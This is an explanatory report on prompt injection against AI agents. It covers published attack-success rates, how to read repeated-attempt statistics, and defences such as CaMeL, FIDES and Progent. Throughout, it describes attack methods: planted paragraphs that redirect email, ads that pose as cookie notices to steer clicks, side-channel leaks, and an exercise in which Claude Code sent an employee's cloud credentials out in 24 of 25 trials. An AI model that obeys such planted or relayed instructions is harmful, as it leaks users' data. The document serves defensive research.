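Anthropic then retired that benchmark because its models scored too close to the maximum to be distinguished. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used a replacement built with Gray Swan, government institutes in Britain and the United States, and other developers. It builds on a public attack competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen because they worked on several models. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2 per cent of cases with one attempt and 2.0 per cent with 15. The rates were 0.5 and 5.5 per cent for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 3.1 and 20.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most capable model in the comparison. For Meta's Muse Spark, the rate with 15 attempts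 was 16.5 per cent.

Anthropic ran this comparison itself, so the results call for some caution, although it tested its own models without their extra safeguards and its rivals' models through public services that may include some. More importantly, the attacks are a fixed set from early 2026, and nobody revised them against Opus 5. Anthropic cites Nasr and colleagues' warning about such sets and therefore also reports tests with attackers that learn. The figures below are for models that reason at length before acting.

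| Setting | Opus 4.8, share of attempts that succeeded | Opus 5, share of attempts that succeeded | Opus 5, scenarios with at least one success | Opus 5 with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 7.03% | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% |
| Operating a computer screen, 200 attempts per scenario | 7.14% | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% |
| Browsing, 10 attempts per scenario | 31.5% | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |

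The coding attacker was trained against earlier models, and Anthropic used it on Opus 5 without retraining it. The result may therefore understate what an attacker trained against Opus 5 could do.

Opus 5 alone still failed 3.7 per cent of the time when browsing. Adding "auto mode", which combines the probes on incoming text with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, reduced that to zero. This result led to The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The classifier checks proposed actions, as Chrome's critic does, so the best result in the table depends on controls around the model, although those controls are themselves models.

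Resistance also varies in ways a customer could hardly predict. In the browser without safeguards, Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, did better than Opus 5, failing 0.93 per cent of the time. Claude Mythos 5 failed 29.7 per cent of the time in the same setting but only 0.45 per cent in coding. Longer reasoning made Opus 4.8 safer in coding but less safe in the browser. In an earlier system card, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt worked 17.8 per cent of the time, and the rate reached 78.6 per cent by the 200th, as VentureBeat reported. A company that changes its model, or puts the same model into a new product, needs to test it again.

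Other developers have published less that a customer could use for this. In a mid-2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave only one score, which covered known attacks on connectors to outside services, and that Google published no injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models. Without rates for repeated attempts, customers can't tell how quickly a determined attacker would get through.

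### From one attempt to a million messages

Anthropic's two figures for Opus 4.7 look inconsistent at first. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.001, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent, but Anthropic reports 5 to 6 per cent.

Rounding could account for the whole gap. A true rate between 0.051 and 0.062 per cent would round to 0.1 per cent at one decimal place, and would give 5 to 6 per cent after 100 independent attempts.

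Clustering could also explain it. Suppose that 7 per cent of the test cases are vulnerable, that each attempt on them succeeds 1.4 per cent of the time, and that the other cases are immune. The average success rate per attempt is then about 0.1 per cent, but after 100 attempts on each case the attacker has succeeded in only about 5.3 per cent of all cases, because repeated attempts on the immune ones achieve nothing. An attacker who learns from failures would succeed in more cases, so rounding, clustering or both must outweigh any learning.

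In Anthropic's later tests of Opus 5 operating a computer screen, all the successful attacks fell in one of 14 scenarios. Overall, 0.54 per cent of 2,800 attempts succeeded, or about 15. The success rate was 7.5 per cent in that scenario, and none of the 2,600 attempts in the other 13 succeeded. If successes had been independent and equally likely in every scenario, about nine of the 14 would have had at least one. Most tasks may therefore be safer than the average suggests, but an attacker who finds the weak one can expect to succeed about once every 13 attempts.

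The average success rate matters more across many users. If attackers send a million hostile messages and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of working, they can expect 1,000 successes. If the true rate is 0.05 per cent, they can expect 500. Clustering doesn't change the expected total, but the successes might all fall on people who use one feature or ask one kind of question. At the single-attempt rates on the newer benchmark, a million messages would produce 2,000 successes against Opus 5 and 31,000 against GPT-5.6 Sol.

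These are illustrations rather than forecasts. The benchmark attacks are stronger than most of what criminals send, because the organisers chose ones that had worked. But a criminal who finds a working text can send it to everyone, and its success rate could be far above the average.

Even a test with no successful attacks does not show that the true success rate is zero. Anthropic's browser test with auto mode had 1,290 attempts in each configuration. If those attempts were independent, a true rate as high as 0.23 per cent, or about 2,300 successes in a million attempts, would still be compatible with zero successes at the 95 per cent confidence level. Attempts within one scenario are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

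### What the developers expect from training

OpenAI does not expect training to eliminate prompt injection. In its December 2025 account of Atlas, it wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that the nature of the attack makes deterministic guarantees difficult. It advises users to keep the agent logged out of sites where possible and to give it narrow instructions. Experts quoted by Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, called the risks "a feature not a bug". Anthropic has been more upbeat about its results. Its employee Boris Cherny called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet", as quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026). But two months before Opus 5, the company had written that protection in the model layer "will never be 100% effective".

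Despite its concession, OpenAI argues that lower success rates make attacks more expensive. If attempts are independent, an attacker needs about 21 attempts on average for one success at a rate of 4.7 per cent, and about 1,000 at 0.1 per cent. Anthropic adds that real attackers usually don't know their target's exact setup and risk detection with each attempt. This argument is good where attempts are expensive or conspicuous. For example, a thief who wants one executive's email cannot send her 1,000 strange messages without someone noticing.

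Training is a weaker deterrent where attempts take almost no effort or money. One planted comment on a popular page can reach every agent that reads it, and a bulk mailer can accept 999 failures for each success. A lower success rate still means fewer victims, but whether it discourages the attacker depends on what each success is worth to him, which depends on what the agent is permitted to do.

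Training against planted text also does not help when the attacker persuades the user to deliver the instructions. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and asked him to run it in Claude Code. The prompt's routine setup steps included one to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 trials. The text came as the user's own request, which ranks above anything a tool returns, and Anthropic concedes that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. It concluded that only limits on the network and the file system could have stopped the theft.

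## CaMeL: permissions that travel with the data

Even after training, the same model both reads untrusted text and chooses the next action. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting these jobs between two models, so that the model that reads the text cannot act. Google DeepMind's CaMeL builds on his proposal by labelling each piece of data with where it came from and who may read it.

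### Two models and a controller

In Willison's design, a privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never receives outside text. A quarantined model processes outside text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tool calls and stores each result as a variable.

If the user wants a summary of her latest email, the privileged model has the controller fetch the message, store it as `VAR1` and get a summary of `VAR1`. The controller passes the message to the quarantined model, stores the summary as `VAR2` and displays it to the user. The privileged model receives the variables' names but not their contents. If the email contains an instruction to delete the user's messages, that instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which has no delete function.

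Willison allowed one exception. The controller may pass an answer to the privileged model if it can verify that the answer is harmless, for instance by checking that the answer belongs to a fixed set of categories.

He called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build, and one mistake that lets outside text through to the privileged model undoes the protection. The quarantined model can still write text that persuades the user to copy encoded private data into a website.

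The design has another gap, because the privileged model can use a variable as an argument in a tool call. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a quarantined model that looks for an email address in outside text. The controller stores the address as a variable, which the privileged model uses to send a message without seeing the address. An attacker who wrote the text can't add a tool call, but he can make the quarantined model return his own address. The controller then sends him the message, using a permission that the task required.

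### How CaMeL runs a request

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It keeps Willison's two models and replaces his controller with an interpreter, a program that executes code line by line. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes an extension of CaMeL, describes how the parts work together.

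1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program that calls tools. It does this before the host fetches any outside data, so a stranger's text cannot influence the program.
2. The interpreter runs the program. Where a line requires someone to read outside text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model and stores the answer in a variable.
3. The interpreter attaches two labels to every value. "Sources" lists where the value came from, and "Readers" lists who may read it.
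4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a Python function. The function receives the call, its arguments and their labels, and returns either "allow" or "deny".

The CaMeL paper calls these labels capabilities, but they differ from Hardy's capabilities, which were tokens a program had to hold to act. In the terms used so far, CaMeL's approach is information-flow control, because its labels describe data and a separate policy determines what the program may do with that data.

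The privileged model has to know the format of every tool's output in advance, because it writes code to parse results it will never see. An ordinary agent can look at a result and work out its structure. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, reports that CaMeL became reasonably useful only after the researchers added output formats to all the tool descriptions. They consider this a modest, one-time job, though it still falls to whoever maintains the tools.

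### One request, with and without an attack

Suppose a user tells her assistant to "send Bob the document he asked for in our last meeting". The notes of the meeting are in a shared file that Bob and a guest from another company can also edit. From her sentence alone, the privileged model writes this program:

```
notes   = latest_meeting_notes("Bob")
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
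title   = ask_reader("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
file    = find_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
```

In this example, the function `ask_reader` calls the quarantined model, and the policy for sending mail requires every recipient to be among the attachment's Readers. When the interpreter computes a value from several others, the result has all of their Sources and only the Readers they have in common, which is the usual rule in information-flow control.

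Now suppose the guest adds a paragraph to the notes telling any assistant that Bob asked for the salary list and has a new email address, which the guest controls. The quarantined model follows the paragraph and returns both false answers. The table compares the two runs and leaves out the user's request, which is a source of every value.

| Variable | Sources | Value without attack | Readers without attack | Value under attack | Readers under attack |
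|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `notes` | Shared notes | Genuine notes | User, Bob, guest | Notes with the guest's paragraph | User, Bob, guest |
| `address` | Shared notes | Bob's address | User, Bob, guest | The guest's address | User, Bob, guest |
| `title` | Shared notes | "Budget draft" | User, Bob, guest | "Salary list" | User, Bob, guest |
| `file` | File store, shared notes | Budget draft | User, Bob | Salary list | User |

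The payroll office may also read the salary list but not the meeting notes, so the combined label names only the user.

The interpreter executes the same five lines with and without the attack. The policy allows the message to Bob, who is among the file's Readers, but under attack it blocks the message to the guest, who is not. The model fails completely, but the host still prevents the theft without having to recognise the paragraph as an attack.

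The guest can still cause lesser harm. If he changes only the title and not Bob's address, he can make the assistant send Bob a different file, as long as Bob is allowed to read it. The policy has no information about which file Bob asked for.

A stricter policy could require the recipient's address to come from the user or her address book. This would block the false address, but it would also block the correct one, because both came from the same shared notes. The request would succeed only if the privileged model wrote a program that looked Bob up in the address book.

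The simple policy has the opposite problem if Bob asked for the budget draft because he had no access to it. He is then not among its Readers, so the policy blocks the message the user wanted to send. The host can ask her to approve it. Narisetty and colleagues write that CaMeL relies on such approvals when a consequential action has to depend on outside data, and that this gives an attacker a person to deceive and tires users with questions.

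### What the guarantee covers

The developers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, the simulated office described above. As Narisetty and colleagues summarise the results, an agent using OpenAI's o3 model solved 77 per cent of the tasks under attack with CaMeL, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. No injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

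*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties that help define CaMeL's threat model, the set of attacks it is supposed to stop. Control-flow integrity means that the planner alone determines which functions run, in what order and under what conditions. Data-flow security means that outside data cannot manipulate the arguments of those functions or the values that decide which branch the program takes. Separating the two models gives CaMeL control-flow integrity even without any policies, but its data-flow security depends on how good the policies and labels are.

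CaMeL's guarantee does not cover false text. If a user asks for a summary of an email, the email's author can still distort the summary. Preventing this is an explicit non-goal of CaMeL.

Side channels, which reveal private data through a program's behaviour, are another exception. The developers demonstrated two against their own system. One used an indirect dependency. For example, if a program opens an outside web page once for every unpaid bill in a private file, the page's owner can learn the number of bills by counting the requests, even though no request contains private data. In the other, the attacker triggered an error. If the error occurs only when a private message contains a certain word, and it stops the program before a request the attacker can observe, he can infer from the missing request that the word was there. The developers also discuss a leak through timing, which their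 implementation reduces.

The labels can be wrong, because somebody has to decide which part of an email header is trustworthy and who counts as the source of a shared file. Narisetty and colleagues write that every system they surveyed leaves this under-specified. These decisions are as much a part of the trusted computing base as the interpreter is. CaMeL also assumes that the user's text is trustworthy. In Anthropic's exercise, the employee pasted a stranger's prompt into Claude Code himself. CaMeL's privileged model could have turned that prompt into a program that uploaded his credentials, and only a policy protecting the credentials would have stopped it.

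### FIDES and label explosion

CaMeL writes its whole program in advance. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that instead keeps the usual loop in which the agent chooses an action, receives a result and chooses again. The host labels everything in the conversation and checks the labels before each tool call.

A simple version needs only two pairs of labels. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes them as trusted or untrusted for integrity, and public or secret for confidentiality. Costa and colleagues also use sets of people. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, then only Bob and Carol may read a text made from both:

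{Ann, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Bob, Carol}

For integrity, the label lists everyone who could have written part of the text, so text drawn from two documents gets the union of their lists. If the same two groups could write to the two documents, all four people may have influenced the result.

A language model's output must inherit every label of its input. An agent's prompt contains the entire conversation, so each new input can add possible writers or remove permitted readers, never the reverse. After the agent has read a few emails to different groups, the user may be the only person allowed to read anything it writes, a problem called label explosion. Narisetty and colleagues trace the integrity half of the rule to Biba's 1977 model, in which a program that reads less trusted data drops to the level of that data.

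Costa and colleagues measured how this affects agents' ability to complete tasks. The table gives the percentage of AgentDojo tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed when there was no attack. "Rules" means the host tracked labels and enforced policies based on them.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
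| FIDES with rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

FIDES recovers some of the lost tasks by hiding data from its planner. When a tool returns an email, the host shows the planner only the fields whose labels would not change the conversation's label, and replaces the others with variables. The planner can pass these variables to tools, as in Willison's design, or have a quarantined model answer a question about their contents.

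Sometimes the planner's next step depends on what a variable contains. Suppose the user asks the agent to check her last three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting it finds to her calendar. The quarantined model reads the emails and may answer only yes or no. The planner reads this answer, which is a single bit of information, too little to carry an instruction. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into another variable, and the planner passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it. FIDES records in the label how much information an answer can carry (a yes or no, a choice from a list, or free text), so a policy can accept the yes but refuse free text from the same email. A stranger can still send an email that causes a false yes and adds an invented meeting to her calendar.

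The policies combine two rules. A consequential call, such as a bank transfer, must come from a trusted context. Data may leave through a channel only if everyone who would receive it is allowed to read it. The second rule limits where data can go but does not prevent an injection from causing a call.

Costa and colleagues count no successful injections against FIDES with these policies. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three, which they dismissed after inspecting them. They make such corrections when the benchmark counted a call that the policy had blocked, when the policy permitted the action, or when the attack only altered text. The second reason is debatable, because posting a permitted message in Slack might be exactly what an attacker wanted. Without policy checks, the ordinary agent let through 152 injections by their count and FIDES let through 21, about as many as the 20 let through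 by a simple filter that picks the agent's tools in advance. Hiding data therefore prevented most of the attacks by itself, and the policies stopped the rest.

FIDES completed about eight percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent under the same rules, and 16 points more when both used o1, a stronger reasoning model. But averaged over the four environments, FIDES with GPT-4o completed about 50 per cent of tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an agent with no rules. The rules don't account for all of this loss, because GPT-4o also often confused the variables.

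Hiding data can also lead to strange decisions. In one banking task, the user wants her password changed if there is a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions because strangers could have written them. GPT-4o judged a transaction suspicious because the amount was large, without looking at the description, and changed the password. The change violated no policy, and the benchmark counted it as a success.

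Like CaMeL, FIDES does not stop every leak. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls may infer something about the private data that led to those calls. To prevent this, the host would have to forbid almost all publicly visible actions once the agent had read secret data, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive. They cite a more permissive approach to label explosion, in which the host works out which messages influenced an answer and has the model rewrite it from those messages alone, so that the new answer inherits fewer labels.

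### Separate checks for each part of an action

FIDES can already apply different rules to the arguments of one call, for example requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text in the message. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) takes this further to address "authority laundering", in which a piece of evidence ends up authorising an action. A coding agent may properly use the log from a failed software test to decide which file to repair, but the log should not also be able to mark the repair as approved or cause a second change to a live system.

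The host therefore checks each protected field, such as the file path, and accepts an outside value only if trusted code has validated it for that field. It also checks the call's effect, which for a software patch is the change to the files rather than the text of the patch. Finally, it checks whether the call is allowed at all, and how often. These permissions all refer to one exact description of the action, so nobody can reuse them for a different action.

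In 400 coding episodes, Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised field, effect or call. The agent completed the task safely in 231 episodes. In another 73 its output was malformed, in 61 the host found no authorisation for the effect, and in 35 the host carried out an authorised change that did not solve the task. Somebody still has to write the code that decides which changes are acceptable, and that code can accept a bad change.

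### Six patterns and what each gives up

Most applications do not need a general-purpose agent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that such an agent can offer reliable safety guarantees with current models, so they ask what narrower agents can do securely. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. They describe six design patterns, including code-then-execute, which CaMeL uses.

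| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Little through outside data | Only planned requests work |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading outside data | Change the arguments, such as the text of an email | The steps cannot depend on what the agent reads |
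| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer | Falsify the answer about his own document | Some tasks cannot be split up this way |
| Dual LLM | A privileged model handles outside data only as variables | Change what the variables contain | More complex software |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Change the data the program handles | The program must anticipate what will happen |
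| Context minimisation | The host removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Plant text in the data that remains | The model loses context |

Context minimisation protects against users who attack the application themselves. A customer might tell a car dealer's chatbot to offer him a large discount. The host turns his message into a database query and then deletes it, so the message cannot affect how the model presents the price.

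Choosing the tools in advance is not enough if the tools are powerful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues imagine a file-sorting assistant that may use only the commands for finding and moving files. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and copy them to a public network drive. With map-reduce, a separate model looks at each file and can only choose a category for it, so a malicious file can affect only how that file is handled.

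Planning in advance should rarely stop a mail and calendar assistant from doing its job, because the user rarely wants a stranger's message to choose the assistant's actions. The AgentDojo tasks partly support this. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response would solve it whatever the data contained. By their classification, only 5 per cent of the workspace tasks depend on the data, compared with about 43 per cent of the Slack tasks and 44 per cent of the banking tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also what an attacker who injects instructions wants it to do.

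Even the mail assistant is still vulnerable when the user asks it to answer a message. Text hidden in that message can make it encode private information in the reply with invisible characters, as Rehberger's attack on Copilot did in a link. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore also discuss having the user review each email before it is sent. They consider this a small burden on a desktop computer but a larger one with a voice assistant, and point out that even a careful reader would not notice invisible characters.

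### Attackers who adapt

The developers of CaMeL and FIDES tested them against attacks that predated the defences. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL and nine other defences against attacks that a language model revises. The model writes an injection, is told only whether it worked, analyses why it failed and writes another. It repeats this six times for each goal, without being told which defence the agent uses.

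PIGuard, a classifier that had blocked every fixed attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, let through 28.0 per cent of the new attacks. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but it also caused the largest loss of usefulness on four of the five models. Ma and colleagues argue that rewording an injection cannot defeat a system that tracks information flow, as long as the system's policies are correct.

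Two of these findings differ from the developers' results. Ma and colleagues report that CaMeL reduced the success rate of the fixed attack to single digits, whereas the developers report no successes within their threat model. Attacks that only alter text may explain some of the gap, because AgentDojo counts them but CaMeL's guarantee doesn't cover them. Ma and colleagues also found a greater loss of usefulness, probably because they tested different models. The developers' 77 per cent came from o3, a strong reasoning model, while Ma and colleagues mostly used small, cheap models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which may be worse at writing a complete program in advance.

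They also found that vague requests are the most dangerous. With no defence, the fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5 per cent of cases when the user let outside content determine the action, as in "do all the tasks on my to-do list", and in 63.9 or 43.3 per cent when the request was more specific. A planner that never sees the to-do list cannot plan the tasks on it, so CaMeL would protect the user partly by leaving those tasks undone.

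Narisetty and colleagues examined whether enforcement outside the model still works when the attacker knows the defence. They tested only Progent, a system that checks each tool call against rules. Their injection presented the harmful action as a step that someone had already approved, to mislead the model that updates the rules. Attacks succeeded 25.8 per cent of the time without Progent. With Progent, the standard attack succeeded 4.2 per cent of the time and the new one 2.6 per cent. These figures are averages of three runs with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

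This is weak evidence that the defence is strong, as the researchers say. The gentler wording may have been less effective at steering the agent. The researchers also did not try an attack that uses only permitted calls, which is the obvious way to attack a system such as CaMeL. In the example above, an attacker who knew the policy for sending mail would ignore the salary list and look for a valuable document that the policy allows the assistant to send him.

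CaMeL is also awkward to test. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) leaves it out of one comparison because its interpreter and its policies, which the developers wrote for a particular benchmark, did not fit the common test setup.

### Plans for a screen the planner cannot see

Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. These agents seem unsuited to the design because they have to see each page before deciding where to click, so the planner writes a program that covers many possible screens. The program might check whether a cookie notice has appeared, dismiss it if so, and otherwise continue. A quarantined model that can read images performs these checks and supplies the position of each button.

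CaMeL's programs averaged 52 lines on AgentDojo, with about 5 tool calls and 4 branches. Programs for tasks on a screen were longer, averaging 213 lines, with 41 tool calls and 40 branches, and about half of their steps were fallbacks that never ran.

Foerster and colleagues report that the system keeps up to 57 per cent of a frontier model's performance, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. On the same 109 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 28 per cent with a single attempt. Repeated attempts may be acceptable for changing a font, but not for paying a bill. They also adapted FIDES, which performed about as well but used 29.6 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, compared with 1.88 times for CaMeL. FIDES uses more because it sends the whole history back to the planner at every step.

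An attacker cannot add a step to these programs but can influence which branch runs. In an attack the researchers call branch steering, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. Most programs for web tasks include a step that dismisses such notices, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the user wants. The quarantined model returns the advertisement's position, and the interpreter, running the program exactly as the planner wrote it, clicks on the advertisement and opens the attacker's site.

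Policies are of little use here, because a click at a point on the screen has no fixed meaning, and Foerster and colleagues left them out of their tests. Christodorescu and colleagues also point out that CaMeL and FIDES assume tools with clear meanings. Foerster and colleagues instead compared the screenshot with the page's underlying code, and had other models check the quarantined model's answer. The imitation notice got past the comparison when the advertisement used a more flexible format, and small changes to an advertisement's pixels got past the other models. The protection again depended on how a model interpreted an attacker's content. ceLLMate's rules for web requests could add a check with a clearer meaning, at least for actions inside a browser.

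### Use in products

Chrome's User Alignment Critic, which CaMeL partly inspired, receives no page content. But Chrome's planning model still reads web pages before it proposes an action, so Chrome has not adopted CaMeL's separation of planning from reading. Google and Microsoft have both published the code of their systems. Narisetty and colleagues mention a deployed form of FIDES that treats unlabelled data as trusted. That default is convenient for developers who add FIDES to existing tools, but it is the reverse of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults, and a single forgotten label could let a stranger's text authorise an action. It is unclear whether any mainstream assistant runs the complete design. A company adopting it would have to describe the output of every tool, label its data and write the policies before anyone could use the assistant.

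## Progent: rules for each tool call, and who writes them

CaMeL requires developers to rebuild the agent around an interpreter and to label its data. *Progent* (2025) describes a lighter host control, which leaves the agent as it is and checks each tool call against a set of rules just before the host runs it. Developers need about ten lines of code to wrap the agent's tools in this check. The protection is only as good as the rules, which somebody has to write.

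### A policy for the mail assistant

A Progent rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on the call's arguments, such as the recipient of a message or the amount of a payment. Each rule also has a priority and a fallback for refused calls. The fallback can stop the agent, prompt the user for a decision, or return a message to the agent.

Suppose the user again asks for a summary of today's mail and wants Ruth to know that she will attend the two o'clock meeting. In plain form, a policy for this request could be:

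```
allow read_mail   when the message arrived today
allow send_mail   when the only recipient is ruth@example.com
                  and there is no attachment
      otherwise   tell the agent "You may write only to Ruth."
refuse every other call
```

Progent applies the last line by default, following Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. It tries the rules in order of priority, and if two have the same priority, it tries the one that forbids first. If the stranger's paragraph makes the model try to send the bank's message to his address, the call fails the condition on recipients and Progent refuses it. In the developers' tests, the agent then usually received the reason for the refusal and a reminder of the user's request, so it could continue the task.

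This policy would still allow a message to Ruth that quotes the bank, because Progent has no labels like CaMeL's to show where the text came from. It would also allow ten messages to Ruth, since a condition can refer only to the arguments of the current call. Progent excludes from its scope attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as a seller's text that persuades a shopping agent to prefer his product. It also excludes attacks on what the agent tells the user, such as a distorted summary.

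### Results with hand-written and model-written rules

The developers tested Progent on AgentDojo and on ASB, a benchmark in which the attacker can also add a malicious tool to the agent's set. The agents in the table below used GPT-4o, which also wrote Progent's rules in the cases where a model wrote them.

| Benchmark | Who wrote the rules | Attack success, without and with Progent | Tasks completed under attack, without and with Progent |
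|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Developers wrote the general rules, GPT-4o those for each task | 41.2% → 2.2% | 53.4% → 61.2% |
| ASB | GPT-4o | 70.3% → 7.3% | 71.1% → 68.6% |
| ASB | Developers | 70.3% → 0% | 71.1% → 69.4% |

When the AgentDojo agents were not under attack, Progent lowered the share of tasks they completed from 79.4 to 76.3 per cent. Under attack, it raised the share, because an agent that cannot carry out the attacker's task is more likely to finish the user's.

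The fall from 41.2 to 2.2 per cent, the paper's best-known result, depends on both hand-written rules and rules generated by GPT-4o. For AgentDojo, the developers' general rules allowed common read-only tools in every task, and GPT-4o selected the other tools each task needed and the arguments allowed for them.

The zero on ASB is less impressive than it looks, because every attack there needs a malicious tool and the developers' rules allowed only tools they trusted. GPT-4o wrote its rules without knowing which tools those were, and most of its failures involved a malicious tool whose name and description closely resembled a real one. The developers doubt that a person without that knowledge would have done better. The comparison therefore shows that whoever installs the tools has information that a rule-writing model lacks.

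A hand-written rule also worked for an agent that answers questions about medical records. An attacker had planted examples in its knowledge base to make it delete the database. The developers forbade the delete command and another command that could run any database query, which blocked every attack. After a refusal, the agent rewrote its code and answered the original question. A rule like this is easy to write because no ordinary question requires deleting the records.

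Progent helps less when the model already resists most attacks. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the agent, Progent cut the attack success rate from 7.2 per cent to 0.9 per cent, or from 45 to 6 of AgentDojo's 629 test cases.

### Two requests about issue 745

The medical agent's general rules hold for every question, but most requests to a general-purpose agent need more specific rules. In the GitLab example from Christodorescu and colleagues, "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done" needs different rules from "summarize issue 745 for me". The researchers list the rights for the comment, and those for the summary follow from the same reasoning.

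| Right | To comment | To summarise |
|---|---|---|
| Open issue 745 | Yes | Yes |
| Write in its comment box | Yes | No |
| Read other issues that it depends on | No | Perhaps |
| Use anything else in GitLab or the browser session | No | No |

Unlike the developer of a phone app, the developer of a browser agent cannot settle these questions before release. If she grants every right a user might need, the agent can comment on any issue even when the user only asked it to summarise one. GitLab's developers could describe what each request to their site does, as ceLLMate requires, but they don't know which issue the user has in mind either.

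An administrator knows more about the user and can set useful limits, such as restricting the agent to the company's own GitLab site and forbidding it to delete projects. But both requests come from the same employee in the same role, perhaps a minute apart. A rule based on her role must always allow comments if she may ever want one. To block comments during the summary, the administrator would have to read her request and write a new rule before the agent started.

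The user knows the task and has already described it in the request. She is unlikely to write it again as conditions on tool arguments, so a program has to translate the request into those conditions. In practice, that program is another language model.

### What the rule-writing model has read

Relying on a model to write the rules seems to return the decision to the component that the host was supposed to restrain. How serious this is depends on what the model reads. If it reads only the user's request and the tool descriptions, planted text cannot influence its choices, as with ceLLMate. Narisetty and colleagues describe another research system, Conseca, as also writing its policy from trusted context. If the model also reads the results of tool calls, it has more information about the task but is exposed to the attacker's text.

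The request alone often contains too little information. Progent instructs the model to restrict an argument only when the request gives an explicit value for it, and never to guess an email address from a name. The user wrote "Ruth", so the model would leave out the address in the policy above and allow the assistant to send mail to anyone, including the stranger. Rules that were too broad in this way let through 9.7 per cent of the attacks on AgentDojo's banking agent.

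Rules can also be too narrow. A user may ask the agent to do whatever a colleague's message says, and the request does not show which tools the agent will need. With rules based only on the request, the Slack agent completed 61.9 per cent of its tasks, compared with 95.2 per cent without rules.

Progent can therefore update the rules as the agent works.

1. After a tool call, a model decides whether the result might help to refine the rules. It sees the call but not the result, so text in the new result cannot affect this decision.
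2. If the answer is yes, the model reads the result and proposes new rules. Its instructions warn it that the result may contain malicious text.
3. The new rules replace the old ones for this task. The developers' general rules stay as they are.

For instance, once the assistant has looked Ruth up in the address book, an update can restrict the recipient to her address. The developers measured the effect of updates with six models writing the rules; the agent always used GPT-4o. The figures are averages over all of AgentDojo, and the completion rates are for runs without an attack.

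| Model writing the rules | Attack success, request only | Attack success, with updates | Tasks completed, request only | Tasks completed, with updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.8% | 2.2% | 70.1% | 76.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.0% | 2.9% | 71.1% | 76.3% |
| o3-mini | 3.2% | 6.7% | 63.9% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.2% | 8.1% | 60.8% | 62.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.5% | 13.8% | 60.8% | 64.9% |
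| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.1% | 19.4% | 61.9% | 64.9% |

When the rules came from the request alone, attacks succeeded between 2.1 and 4.0 per cent of the time, whichever model wrote the rules. Updating the rules improved both security and usefulness with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but with Llama it made attacks about nine times as likely to succeed. The developers suggest that weaker models used false information or obeyed planted instructions while rewriting the rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also warns that hostile text in a tool result may cause an update to loosen the rules. Progent enforces the updated rules exactly as written, so when a model can update them, the application's security again depends on how well that model resists prompt injection.

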